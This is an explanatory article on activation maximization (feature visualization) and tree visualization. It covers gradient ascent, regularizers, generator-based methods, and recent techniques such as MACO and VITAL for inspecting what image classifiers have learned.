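# Activation maximization and tree visualization: looking at what a neural network or a tree model has learned

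## What does it mean to look at what a model has learned?

Activation maximization and tree visualization are methods for inspecting a trained machine-learning model. Activation maximization constructs an input, usually an image, that makes a chosen part of a neural network respond as strongly as possible. A person then looks at the image and tries to work out what that part responds to. Many papers call this method feature visualization. Tree visualization applies to decision trees, which make predictions through a sequence of simple tests. It draws those tests so that a person can follow them from the top down to a prediction. Researchers also train decision trees to imitate models that nobody can read directly, such as neural networks, and then draw those trees.

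Both methods belong to interpretability, the study of what models learn and why they behave as they do. The field exists because nobody picks a model's internal numbers, often millions of them, or decides what they will encode. Engineers write a training procedure, which adjusts the numbers until the model's outputs fit a set of examples. Good test results don't show what the model has learned. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that two models with identical outputs can compute them in radically different ways, one using robust features of the input and the other a brittle shortcut. For instance, a classifier that separates wolves from huskies might rely on snow in the background, and it would pass any test in which the wolves stand in snow and the huskies don't.

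### Layers, units and gradients

A neural network is a calculation in layers. An image classifier starts from the colour values of the pixels (150,528 numbers for a colour image 224 pixels on each side), and each layer computes a new list of numbers from the list before it. The smallest piece of a layer is a neuron. It multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and in a very common design outputs zero if the sum is negative:

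u(x) = max(0, w · x + b)

Here x is the list of incoming numbers, w is the list of weights, and b is the constant. Training determines w and b, which then stay fixed. The neuron's activation is the number it outputs for a given input.

Many image networks use convolutional layers, in which a group of neurons called a channel shares one set of weights, and each neuron applies them to a different patch of the image. A channel can therefore respond to a pattern wherever it occurs in the image, and researchers usually sum or average its neurons' activations to get a single activation for the channel. A unit is any part of a network whose output is a number that one can study, whether a neuron, a channel, an output class or a weighted combination of neurons. According to the textbook chapter *Learned Features*, units in the first layers of a typical image classifier respond to edges and simple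 textures, units in later layers to more complex patterns, and units in the last convolutional layers to objects or parts of objects.

The final layer has one unit for each output class, that is, for each label the network can assign. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, an early paper on visualizing image classifiers, studied a network with 1,000 such classes and 1.2 million training photographs. The raw score of a class is its logit. A last step, the softmax, converts the logits S into probabilities that add up to one:

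P(c) = exp(S(c)) / Σ exp(S(k)), with the sum running over all classes k

The difference between a class's logit and its probability matters when we want to know what the class unit responds to. Suppose a network has only two classes, with logits 2 and 1. The class with the higher logit then has a probability of about 0.73. If the other logit drops to −3, that probability rises to 0.99, although the evidence for the class has not changed. Simonyan and colleagues looked for images with a high logit because a search for high probability can succeed just by lowering the other classes' logits.

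For a given unit and input, the gradient lists how fast the unit's activation rises as each input number increases slightly while the others stay fixed. For example, if a unit has two inputs and its activation is 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 1, its gradient is (3, −2), so raising the first input by 0.01 adds 0.03 to the activation, and raising the second by the same amount subtracts 0.02. The gradient points in the direction that raises the activation fastest. In this example it is the same for every input, but for a unit deep inside a network it varies from image to image, so it reliably predicts only the effect of small changes. Training uses gradients to adjust the weights while the examples stay fixed, whereas activation maximization holds the weights fixed and uses gradients to adjust the image in many small steps.

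### Why a network needs a revealing input and a tree does not

A decision tree works differently. One small textbook tree predicts from the weather whether people will play outdoors. It first tests the outlook. If the sky is overcast, the prediction is "play". If it is sunny, the tree tests the humidity, and if it is rainy, the wind. Each test is a split, each end point that holds a prediction is a leaf, and the chain of tests from the top to one leaf is a path. For example, "sunny, high humidity, don't play" is a path. An algorithm normally chooses the splits from data, so a tree is also learned.

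The tree's tests are readable because they use named variables from the data, such as outlook and humidity, so they only need to be laid out clearly. This holds as long as the variables mean something. A tree that tests the brightness of single pixels is no easier to understand than a network. A neuron in the middle of a network has no such label. Its weights apply to the activations of other unlabeled neurons, so nobody could tell from reading them whether the neuron responds to fur or to brickwork. To find that out, a person has to see inputs that activate it.

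There are two ways to get such inputs. The simpler is to run a large collection of real images through the network and keep those that activate the unit most strongly, which are called dataset examples. These can be ambiguous because things in real photographs occur together. In an example from *Learned Features*, the top images for a channel all show a dog with a tennis ball, so nobody can tell from them whether the channel responds to the dog, the ball or both. The other way is to search for an image that activates the unit strongly, constructing it from scratch. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, probably the best-known guide to the technique, argue that such a synthetic image separates the cause of the activation from things that merely occur with it, because adding a ball that contributes nothing would not increase the activation. They also acknowledge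 that dataset examples have the advantage of variety, since a collection includes images that activate the unit only moderately, while a search generally yields a single extreme case.

A single neuron may respond to more than one thing. Olah and colleagues show one that responds to cat faces, fox faces and car bodies. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. The leading explanation, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) explores in small artificial networks, is that a network represents more properties of its inputs than it has neurons, so several properties must share each neuron. This remains a hypothesis for large models. Neurons can also be polysemantic when the network has enough of them to give each property its own. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two properties and two neurons, where each property is spread evenly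 over both neurons, so both neurons respond to both properties.

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to undo this mixing. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. Each item, called an SAE feature, is a fixed pattern of activation across the layer's neurons, and nearly all items are switched off for any one input. An SAE feature is often closer to a single meaning than a neuron is, and it can serve as a unit like any other. However, Barez and colleagues report that when researchers retrain a sparse autoencoder from a different random start, often fewer than half of its features stay the same, so the dictionary should not be taken as the true set of patterns the network uses.

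### Three claims that a picture may seem to support

Suppose a synthetic image for some channel shows dog fur. A viewer may conclude that dog fur excites the channel most, that the channel responds to dog fur in ordinary photographs, or that the network called a particular photograph "terrier" because of the fur. These are separate claims about the channel's peak response, its ordinary behaviour, and the reason for a given answer. They are easily confused, and each needs its own evidence. In the following sections, a study counts as evidence only for the claim it tests.

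What excites a unit most is the easiest of these to check. One can feed the synthetic image to the network and compare the unit's activation with its activations on real images. But a search that follows the gradient finds only a local peak, where no small change to the image would raise the activation. A very different image may excite the unit just as much or more.

The input that activates a neuron most may look nothing like the inputs it usually responds to. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, retell Ferenc Huszár's example of a neuron that responds to images of random noise, like television static. A search for the best possible input to this neuron may return a plain grey square. Suppose that the neuron's activation rises with the probability density of an image under the noise distribution. That density is highest at the average of all noise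 images, which is uniform grey. But when an image has 150,528 independent values, nearly all noise samples lie in a thin shell about 388 standard deviations from that average. The grey square is therefore the input that activates the neuron most, but someone who had seen only the square would never guess that the neuron detects static.

Real inputs are a better guide to ordinary behaviour, but the conclusions depend on which inputs are examined. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most strongly activate single neurons in BERT, a Google language model. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a collection of questions on the website Quora asked about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia passages began with a date and reported an event, and those from a collection of novels described someone taking an object out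 of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. Any one of these sets alone would have persuaded most readers that they had found the neuron's meaning. Across four collections, each neuron showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns. A claim about ordinary behaviour therefore always concerns some range of inputs, and the few strongest examples from one source cover very little of that range.

Explaining why a network gave a particular answer is harder still, because the explanation has to cover the whole calculation for that input. A channel can respond dependably to fur and still contribute almost nothing to the answer "terrier", if later layers give its output little weight or if other channels carry the same information. Leavitt and Morcos warn that pictures of single neurons encourage viewers to assume that the neuron is responsible for a clearly defined part of the network's task and that its behaviour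 is representative of the network's. A picture supports neither assumption. Researchers usually test a unit's role by intervention, silencing the unit or forcing its activation up and measuring how the output changes. Shi and colleagues grade claims about what a network represents on a scale of six levels, and intervention enters only at the fifth. The sixth requires an account that correctly predicts what the network would do in situations that weren't used to form the account.

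The reasons for a prediction seem easier to find in a tree, since the path an input takes through the tree is the calculation that produced the prediction. Whether that path is a good explanation is debatable. If the tree is a surrogate, trained by researchers to reproduce another model's outputs, the path shows only how the surrogate reached its prediction. The original model may have reached the same output in a different way.

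People often use a heat map, or saliency map, to see why an image classifier gave a certain answer. It marks the pixels of one image that mattered most to the output. Saliency maps are easy to confuse with activation maximization, partly because Simonyan and colleagues presented both in the same paper and computed both from the gradient of a class score. For the saliency map, they computed the gradient once for a given photograph and coloured each pixel by the gradient's size. For the class image, they followed the gradient through many steps to an artificial picture that isn't based on any particular photograph. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) make the same distinction in *Don't trust your eyes*, where they say that saliency methods are meant to explain how a network responds to an individual sample, while feature visualization is meant to explain what a unit is sensitive to in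 general. A drawing of a whole decision tree is also general, since it contains the path for every input the tree could receive.

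## How does activation maximization build an image that excites a unit?

Activation maximization turns the hunt for a revealing image into an optimization problem, in which the goal is the image with the highest score:

x* = arg max [ a(x) − R(x) ]

Here a(x) is the chosen unit's activation for the image x, R(x) is a penalty that is large for images the researcher wants to avoid, and x* is the image that maximizes the difference. The survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) fits most published versions of the method into this form. The versions differ mainly in the penalty, but also in the unit they target.

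Even in the simplest case, a first-layer neuron, the search needs some limit on the image. The neuron computes a weighted sum of pixel values, so doubling every pixel value doubles the sum, and no image maximizes it. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), who named the method in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, therefore searched only among images of a fixed length, defined as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values.

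### Climbing the gradient

A neuron with two input pixels, weights 3 and 4, and no constant has the activation a(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂. The image's length is fixed at 1, and the search starts at the image (0, 1), where the activation is 4. The gradient is (3, 4). A step of size 0.1 adds a tenth of the gradient to the image, which gives (0.3, 1.4). The search then divides both pixels by the new length, about 1.43, to get about (0.21, 0.98), with an activation of 4.54. Two more steps raise the activation to 4.79 and then 4.91. The search approaches (0.6, 0.8), where the activation is 5. A further step from there only makes the image longer, and the rescaling reverses that.

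The best image is a scaled-down copy of the weights. This is true of any first-layer neuron, so a researcher can display its weights as a picture and skip the search. Deeper units offer no such shortcut, because their gradient differs from image to image, and the search has to recompute it after every step:

1. Start from an image, usually random noise.
2. Run the image through the network and compute the unit's activation.
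3. Work backwards through the layers to get the gradient of the activation with respect to every pixel.
4. Add a small multiple of the gradient to the image.
5. Rescale, smooth or otherwise restrain the image.
6. Return to step 2, and stop once the activation has almost ceased to rise or after a set number of steps.

Erhan and colleagues ran this loop on small networks trained on 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits and on 12-by-12-pixel patches of photographs. After each step, they rescaled the image to the average length of the real examples. They tried nine random starting images for every unit, and most led to roughly the same pattern. This surprised them because a third-layer unit's activation is a complicated function of the image and could easily have had many separate peaks. When they moved to 20-by-20-pixel patches, different starts no longer reached a common peak. They suspected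 that the earlier results had been consistent only because the data were simple.

Simonyan and colleagues applied the method to a full-sized photograph classifier and replaced the fixed length with a penalty. They maximized the class's logit minus λ‖x‖², where ‖x‖² is the image's squared length and λ sets the penalty's strength. In the two-pixel example, the best image is then (3, 4) divided by 2λ. With λ = 2.5 this is (0.6, 0.8) again, and a larger λ gives a fainter version of the same picture. They started from an image of zeros, which represented the average photograph because their network was trained on photographs with that average subtracted. They added the average back at the end.

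The next change made the loop more flexible. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, separated the climb from the restraint:

x ← r( x + η ∇a(x) )

The search takes a gradient step of size η and then applies an operation r, which returns a slightly more regular version of the image. If r multiplies every pixel by a number just below one, it has the same effect as Simonyan and colleagues' penalty. But r can also do something that doesn't correspond to any penalty, such as setting the faintest pixels to zero.

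### Choosing what to maximize

The loop can raise any number that the network computes smoothly from the image, so the researcher has to choose one. A single neuron in a convolutional layer depends on only one patch of the image. In AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier used in many of these studies, the patch is 11 pixels wide for the first convolutional layer and 163 pixels wide for the fifth, according to *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2015). Pixels outside the patch have a gradient of zero, so the loop doesn't change them. If the target is a whole channel, the same pattern can excite its neurons at many positions, so it often repeats across the image. Most of the pictures in *Feature Visualization* show channels.

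Vision transformers, a newer kind of image network, cut the image into patches and keep a list of numbers for each patch. They have no convolutional channels, so *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) treats one position in that list as a channel and combines its values over all the patches. The rest of the loop is the same.

A researcher can also target an entire layer, as in DeepDream, which Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) described in *Inceptionism*, a Google blog post that made such images famous. The search usually starts from a photograph and raises the sum of the squares of all the activations in a layer. The gradient of a² is 2a times the gradient of a, so a neuron with an activation of 10 has ten times as much influence on the next step as an equally sensitive neuron with an activation of 1. The search therefore exaggerates whatever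 the layer already detects. If a cloud looks a little like a bird, the first steps make it more birdlike, which strengthens the layer's response to birds, and later steps exaggerate the likeness further. Lower layers produce strokes and simple ornaments, while higher layers produce whole objects. In the post's examples these were mostly animals, because the network had learned mostly from pictures of animals. Mordvintsev and colleagues also fed the output back in, zooming a little each time, to get an endless series of new scenes. The pictures give a rough idea of how abstract a layer's patterns are, but hundreds of channels contribute to them at once, so they reveal little about what any one channel detects.

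For an output class the choice is between the logit and the probability. Simonyan and colleagues tried both and got clearer pictures from the logit. Besides the search's freedom to suppress the other classes, the gradient of the probability suggests a second explanation:

∇P(c) = P(c) · [ ∇S(c) − Σ P(k) ∇S(k) ], with the sum running over all classes k

The subtracted sum rewards suppressing other classes, while the factor P(c) in front can make the gradient very small. If a network with 1,000 classes gives them all equal logits for the starting image, P(c) is 0.001, so the gradient is a thousandth of the bracketed term and the search barely moves. Taking the logarithm of the probability removes this factor but keeps the subtracted sum. Nguyen and colleagues report that the logarithm works well, which suggests that the small gradient was the main problem with raw probabilities, although their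 searches also used a learned model of real images. *Feature Visualization* reports that a similar reformulation gave no improvement over raw probabilities. It is fairly well established that logits give better pictures when the regularizer is weak, but the reason is much less clear.

Logits also have a drawback. An image that raises the logit for "hartebeest", an African antelope, will probably raise the one for "impala" too, possibly even higher, because the two animals look alike. The image then shows what counts as evidence for a hartebeest but not what distinguishes it from an impala. To show the difference, Nguyen and colleagues suggest maximizing the logarithm of the probability, or raising one logit while lowering the other.

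### Why the plain search produces noise

Without a good regularizer, the loop usually produces something like coloured static. Nguyen and colleagues show an image that a network classifies as a bell pepper but that no person would recognize as one. Tuning the step size carefully doesn't help. If the search runs long enough, traces of a recognizable pattern tend to appear, but noise still dominates.

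The unit really does respond strongly to the static, so the search has worked. Training used only photographs and did not determine how the network should respond to other images. Mahendran and Vedaldi call such networks essentially "unspecified" outside the range of natural images. Nearly all possible pixel arrangements lie outside that range, so it is unsurprising that some produce high activations.

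The noise is also high-frequency, meaning that it changes sharply from one pixel to the next, whereas a low-frequency pattern changes slowly across the image. This is partly because convolutional networks shrink an image as it passes through their layers, often using strided convolutions, which apply their weights only at every second position. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) explains how this makes the gradient uneven. Suppose that each neuron covers three pixels in a row and that neighbouring neurons are two pixels apart. The first neuron covers pixels 1 to 3, the second 3 to 5, and the third 5 to 7. Pixels 3 and 5 then influence two neurons each, but pixel 4 influences only one. If the weights are all equal, the gradient at pixels 3 and 5 is twice as large as at pixel 4. In two dimensions the imbalance multiplies, and some pixels get four times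 the gradient of others nearby. Every step of the search therefore adds a faint checkerboard to the image. Several such layers in a row often compound the effect and add checkerboards at coarser scales.

Pooling layers also shrink the image. The common version, max pooling, keeps only the largest activation in each small group. During backpropagation, the whole gradient goes to the neuron that had that activation. Odena and colleagues believe this causes the less orderly noise that appears alongside the checkerboards.

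Yosinski and colleagues tentatively offer another explanation. In the first layer of the networks they examined, the five edge detectors for the coarsest patterns averaged an activation of 90 on real photographs, while the five for the finest patterns averaged 5.4. A second-layer neuron that combines both kinds of information may need much larger weights for the fine detectors to keep the coarse ones from dominating. The gradient passes back through the same weights, so it would be largest for fine detail. This could add to the effect of strides and pooling.

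The noise is closely related to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. The procedure for making them is nearly the same, except that it starts from a photograph. Nguyen and colleagues mention a picture of a school bus that a network labels "ostrich" after changes that leave it looking almost the same. Small changes can have a large effect because an image contains so many numbers. Suppose an image has 150,528 pixel values and the gradient has an average size of 0.01 for each. Moving every value by 0.01 in the direction that raises the activation adds about 15 to it, as long as the gradient stays roughly constant over that distance. No single change is visible or important, but together they outweigh what the photograph shows. A search that starts from noise can exploit the same small effects, and maximizing a(x) alone does not steer it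 towards a picture of a bird.

### Hand-designed regularizers

Mordvintsev and colleagues found that searching for a "banana" image from random noise didn't work well until they required neighbouring pixels to be correlated, as they are in photographs. Such requirements narrow the search, so the resulting picture shows what excites the unit most among, for example, smooth images or images that still excite it after a small shift. This may be very different from what excites the unit most overall.

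The penalty on an image's length is too weak for the purpose. It stops a few extreme pixels from dominating the picture but doesn't distinguish between a smooth image and a noisy one of the same length. Total variation does, because it adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Apart from a constant that sets its scale, the penalty that Mahendran and Vedaldi use is

R(x) = Σ [ (x(v, u+1) − x(v, u))² + (x(v+1, u) − x(v, u))² ]^(β/2)

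where x(v, u) is the pixel in row v and column u, and the sum runs over all pixels and the three colours. The exponent β determines which kinds of change are expensive. Consider a row of pixels that goes from black (0) to white (1). With β = 1, a single jump costs 1, and ten steps of 0.1 also cost 1 in total, so a sharp edge is no more expensive than a gradual one. With β = 2, the jump still costs 1, but the ten steps cost only 10 × 0.01 = 0.1. The search then prefers gradual changes, and edges blur. Setting β = 1 isn't a satisfactory way out, because it leaves isolated spikes in the image. The penalty for a sharp change depends on the length of its boundary, and the boundary around a single pixel is very short. Mahendran and Vedaldi normally use β = 2 and accept the blur.

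Blurring the image during the search has a similar effect. Yosinski and colleagues did this after every fourth step to save computing time. Both methods suppress the checkerboards and static, but they also remove fine detail that the unit may respond to, such as sharp edges, hair or the weave of a fabric. If a unit detects fine stripes, a strong blur can erase the stripes from its image. A bilateral filter, which smooths an image but mostly preserves edges, does somewhat better.

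Yosinski and colleagues added two more operations, which set a pixel to zero if it is faint or if it contributes little to the activation. Each of their regularizers could ruin the picture when it was too strong, so they tried 300 random combinations of settings and picked four that complemented each other. For the class "gorilla", the four produce different pictures even though the network and the unit are the same. Some contain fine detail, others only broad shapes, and some consist of sparse outlines on an empty background. The style of a synthetic image is therefore largely the researcher's choice, and only features that persist across several settings are good evidence about the unit. People also chose the settings by eye, and a setting that makes pictures look like gorillas isn't necessarily the one that best represents what the unit detects.

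Random shifts, often called jitter, move the image a few pixels before each step, so only patterns that excite the unit at many offsets can build up. In the example with the strided convolution, a shift of one pixel swaps the pixels that get a double share of the gradient with those that get a single share. Over many steps the shares even out, and the checkerboard fades. Odena and colleagues demonstrated this with DeepDream, which produced severe artifacts when the image stayed in the same position and much milder ones when its position changed at every step. For AlexNet's "tree frog" unit, Mahendran and Vedaldi got larger and crisper shapes with jitter than without it. Small random rotations and changes of size apply the same idea.

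These transformations have a clear advantage over smoothing because they don't blur edges directly, but they remove sensitivity to exact placement. Adversarial noise often depends on exact alignment, but the pattern a unit really detects might depend on it too. If a unit responds only when a pattern has a precise angle, size or position, a search that keeps changing all three will understate that precision or find a different pattern that tolerates the changes.

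The last common remedy keeps the same objective but changes the coordinates of the search. Nearby pixels in photographs usually have similar values, and gradient ascent on separate pixels doesn't take this into account. Olah and colleagues instead describe the image as a sum of waves, from slow to rapid, called the Fourier basis. They rescale the waves so that each carries equal energy in typical photographs, and the search adjusts their strengths. They treat colours in a similar way, since the red, green and blue values of real pixels also tend to rise and fall together. Coordinates that no longer vary together are called decorrelated.

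Two pixels with values x₁ = s + 0.1d and x₂ = s − 0.1d show the effect, where s is their shared brightness and d controls the difference between them. If the gradient with respect to the pixels is (5, −3) and the step size is 0.1, a step on the pixels themselves changes them by +0.5 and −0.3, which moves them in opposite directions. A step on s and d instead raises s by 0.1 × (5 − 3) = 0.2 and d by 0.1 × 0.1 × (5 + 3) = 0.08. The pixels then change by +0.208 and +0.192, so they brighten almost equally. The activation still rises, but by about 0.46 instead of the 3.4 from the ordinary step.

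The improvement comes from the rescaling. Without it, switching to waves only rotates the coordinates, and plain gradient ascent would follow essentially the same path as before. Zhu and Cangelosi also search in the Fourier basis, and they credit the basis itself with suppressing noise. But their printed algorithm has no rescaling step, so most of the suppression may come from the random shifts, rotations and changes of size they also apply.

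In principle, the search can still reach every image in the decorrelated basis, and the peaks are the same. In practice, the pictures in *Feature Visualization* keep improving as the number of steps grows exponentially, which suggests that the search slows down without reaching a peak. Fine detail builds up last, so the picture for a unit that depends on it may be too smooth when the search stops. Olah and colleagues couldn't tell whether the new basis only speeds up the search or also steers it towards different peaks.

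Their full recipe takes 2,560 steps in the decorrelated basis to produce one clean image. Each step pads the image by 16 pixels, shifts it by up to 16 pixels, scales it by up to 5 percent, rotates it by up to 5 degrees, shifts it again by up to 8 pixels and crops off the padding. Eight years later, Zhu and Cangelosi used the same general approach, with 1,000 steps, on three convolutional networks and a vision transformer with about 86 million weights.

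There is some evidence that regularizers make such images easier to read. Mahendran and Vedaldi showed 13 people pairs of images made with no, weak or strong regularization and asked which was easier to understand. At least a little regularization was always better than none, and for the deepest layers people clearly preferred strong regularization. The study was small, and its images came from a related task, reconstructing a photograph from a layer's activations. It also measured only how easy the images were to understand, and an easily understood image can still give the wrong idea of the unit.

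### Why construct an image when real ones are available?

Nguyen and colleagues list several reasons why dataset examples can't replace activation maximization. A photograph can be ambiguous, like the one of the dog with the tennis ball. The collection may not contain the images that would excite the unit most. Researchers usually look at only the top nine photographs, which may all show the same one of several things that the unit responds to. And sometimes outsiders have access to the network but not to its training photographs.

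The main argument for synthesis is that it can resolve such ambiguities. A search that starts from noise adds structure only by following the gradient, so it won't add a ball if balls have no effect on the unit's activation. Synthesis also lets researchers ask questions that collections of photographs weren't made to answer, such as how an image would have to change to excite a second unit as well.

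This argument is sound only if the gradient alone determines what the search adds, and a regularizer also influences the image. The argument also doesn't establish how much each part of the picture matters. Yosinski and colleagues point out that the gradient is almost never exactly zero, so pixels far from the main object also form patterns that raise the activation a little. A faint ball might appear because balls help very slightly, and a viewer could easily mistake it for half of what the unit detects. The researchers' operation for removing pixels with small contributions was meant to address this problem. Only experiments with viewers can show whether people can tell from the finished pictures what causes the unit to activate.

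A single synthetic image can also make a unit seem more specific than it is. For one channel in *Feature Visualization*, the image had two eyes and downward curves, and looked like the top of a dog's head. Different random starts often lead to similar pictures, so Olah and colleagues generated several images at once and added a term to the objective that rewarded differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had upward curves, but they all had a furry texture. The dataset examples supported the idea that the channel responds to this texture, and included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. Rewarding differences can also introduce details unrelated to the unit. Still, the example is a good reason to use both methods, with synthetic images to suggest what a unit responds to and real ones to check it.

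Synthesized images are unlike anything the network normally receives. Even with good regularizers, an image for "bell pepper" tends to show scattered pieces of shiny green skin but no complete pepper. Mahendran and Vedaldi got similar jumbles for swans, geese and cheeseburgers, and concluded that the class units hardly depend on how an object's parts are arranged. Nguyen and colleagues are less sure. The network may have learned only the parts, or it may have learned the whole pepper too, but adding another patch of skin is easier than assembling a whole when the search adjusts pixels one by one. We can't tell from the picture alone which explanation is right. The regularizers in this section don't help, because they deal with neighbouring pixels and small movements, and a scatter of smooth fragments can satisfy them as well as a complete pepper does. To get whole objects, researchers have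 to build in a model of what real images look like, and part of the resulting picture may come from that model and not from the unit.

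## How do models of real images make the results easier to recognize?

Methods for producing images of whole objects differ in how much they rely on real photographs. Some use only simple statistics from photographs, while others search only among images that a complete image generator can produce. The more a method relies on photographs, the more realistic its images usually are, but the harder it is to tell which details come from the network being studied.

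### Searching over a generator's code

One of the most restrictive approaches came early. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, stopped adjusting pixels and placed a second network, a generator, in front of the classifier. The generator turns a list of numbers, called a code, into an image, and the search changes only the code:

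y* = arg max [ a(G(y)) − λ‖y‖ ]

Here y is the code, G(y) is the image the generator makes from it, a is the unit's activation, and ‖y‖ is the code's length. At each step, the gradient passes back through the classifier to the image and then through the generator to the code. The penalty is light (λ = 0.005). Most of the constraint comes from the generator, because the search can return only images it can produce.

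The generator had learned to rebuild photographs from the activations they caused in one layer of CaffeNet, a minor variant of AlexNet. The photographs came from ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled pictures. Each rebuilt image had to match the original in its pixels and in the activations it caused in a comparison network. It also had to be classified as real by another network that was learning to tell rebuilt images from real ones.

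Codes from convolutional layers still produced repeated fragments, while codes from the sixth layer, where every neuron receives information from the whole image, produced coherent objects such as a table lamp. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a sixth-layer code can specify whether there is one robin or four, whereas a search over convolutional codes has to determine each part of the image separately.

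These whole objects might have come from the generator rather than the classifier. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* describes a test of this. The researchers trained three new classifiers, each on 1,000 ordinary classes and 1,000 altered copies of them. They altered the photographs by cutting them into quarters and shuffling the pieces for one classifier, swapping the colour channels for another, and blurring them for the third. With the same generator as before, the images for the altered classes came out cut up, wrongly coloured or blurred, while those for the ordinary classes often had coherent objects, realistic colours and sharp detail. So the generator wasn't imposing these properties on every unit.

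Another experiment helps explain the scattered pepper. Even with the generator, some class units produced pictures of incomplete objects. Only 2 percent of the training photographs for "school bus" showed the bus in a standard, complete view, compared with 31 percent for "table lamp". The researchers took five classes that had produced incomplete objects, moved the standard views into separate classes, and trained a new network. The units for these new classes produced pictures of an entire bus and a terrier standing on its feet. At least some of the incomplete pictures therefore reflect the training photographs rather than a weakness of the search.

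The method is now mainly of historical interest. Its pictures were worse for GoogLeNet and ResNet, two deeper classifiers built differently from CaffeNet, and training a new generator for every network takes a lot of computation. The tests covered only coarse properties such as colour and layout, so they can't show that a particular object in a picture comes from the unit.

### Bees, flowers and text prompts

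*DiffExplainer* (Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues, 2024) replaced the generator with a diffusion model, a network that produces an image by removing noise from a random pattern in several steps. A text prompt guides this process, and the search adjusts the prompt by directly changing the numbers that represent its words, rather than by choosing different words. The search draws fresh noise at each of its own steps so that the prompt works for many random patterns.

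For CaffeNet's "bee" unit, the 2016 generator produced images of bees, while DiffExplainer produced images of flowers. Pennisi and colleagues conclude that the classifier has learned to treat flowers as evidence for bees, and that the older generator hides this because it can only produce images like its training photographs. For the "flagpole" unit, DiffExplainer produced the US flag without a pole.

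This is plausible, but the pictures don't establish it. Flowers may raise the logit for "bee" without raising it the most, and a text-to-image model may generate flowers more easily than bees. Comparing the unit's activation on the two pictures would show which is closer to the maximum. Testing whether flowers also influence the classifier on an ordinary photograph of a bee would take an intervention, such as erasing the flowers.

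In one study, 100 graduate students in computer science judged how well each method's images resembled the highlighted parts of real photographs. DiffExplainer scored 3.08 out of 5 on average, and an older method that optimizes the image directly scored 2.40. But DiffExplainer's search sometimes gets stuck, depending on its random start, and produces unclear images.

### MACO: fixing the strength of each frequency

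In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) avoided generators because nobody can separate a generator's contribution from that of the network under study. Their method, MACO, takes a single statistic from real photographs.

They first looked at why the Fourier-based search of 2017 fails on newer networks. They used it to make ten images for each of the 1,000 classes of a vision transformer and found that the images had far more energy at high spatial frequencies than photographs do. They didn't see this in older networks such as VGG, a classifier from 2014. The 2017 search starts with a bias towards low frequencies, but nothing stops it from strengthening high ones, which eventually dominate the images in deep networks.

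MACO removes that freedom. Each wave in an image has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which is the position of its crests. MACO sets every magnitude to its average over a collection of photographs and lets the search change only the phases:

x = F⁻¹( r · e^(iφ) )

In this formula r holds the fixed magnitudes, φ holds the phases, and F⁻¹ adds up the waves to make the image x.

Changing only the phases can alter a picture a great deal. For example, a row of pixels can be made from two waves of fixed strength, cos(t) + ⅓ cos(3t + φ). With φ = 0, the brightness falls from 1.33 at t = 0 to 0.47 at t = π/4, which gives a narrow bright line. With φ = π, it rises from 0.67 to 0.94 between the same points, as part of a broad plateau with steep sides. Psychological experiments have also found that people recognize objects mainly from phase, so the search can still adjust what matters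 most to a viewer. It cannot produce static, because static needs strong high frequencies.

The constraint also replaces most of the earlier techniques. MACO needs only two random transformations, cropping and added noise, while the 2017 method used about a dozen for VGG. Fel and colleagues tested the images on six other classifiers. When the images were made from a vision transformer, these classifiers identified the intended class in 48 to 84 percent of cases for MACO and 25 to 62 percent for the 2017 method. For ResNetV2, a deep convolutional network, they did so in 82 to 97 percent of cases for MACO and 20 to 64 percent for the 2017 method.

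The MACO paper also reports a study with 174 people. Participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a different part covered, and had to choose the copy that would activate a class unit more. People who had seen MACO images for the unit chose correctly significantly more often than people who had seen images from the 2017 method. People who had seen the 2017 images did not do significantly better than people who had seen no images. All the units were output classes, so the study doesn't show that MACO helps with units in the middle of a network.

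A natural mix of frequencies doesn't guarantee a useful picture either. In *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) used MACO to make a joint image for the six neurons that had contributed most to a prediction. The classifier gave the joint image the same label as the original for 92 percent of images with ResNet-50, but only 11 percent with a vision transformer. When they replaced the transformer's neurons with SAE features, the figure rose to 99 percent, so the choice of unit was a bigger problem for this transformer than the way of making the image.

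### VITAL: matching the activations of real images

MACO still maximizes activation, so a pattern that excites a channel, such as a dog's ear, tends to fill the image. In a photograph of a dog, that channel is strongly active in only one or two places. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) therefore adjusts a synthetic image until its activations in several layers of the network are distributed like those of real reference images, instead of maximizing activation. For a class, the references are 50 random training photographs. For a hidden unit, they are the 50 patches of real images that activate it most.

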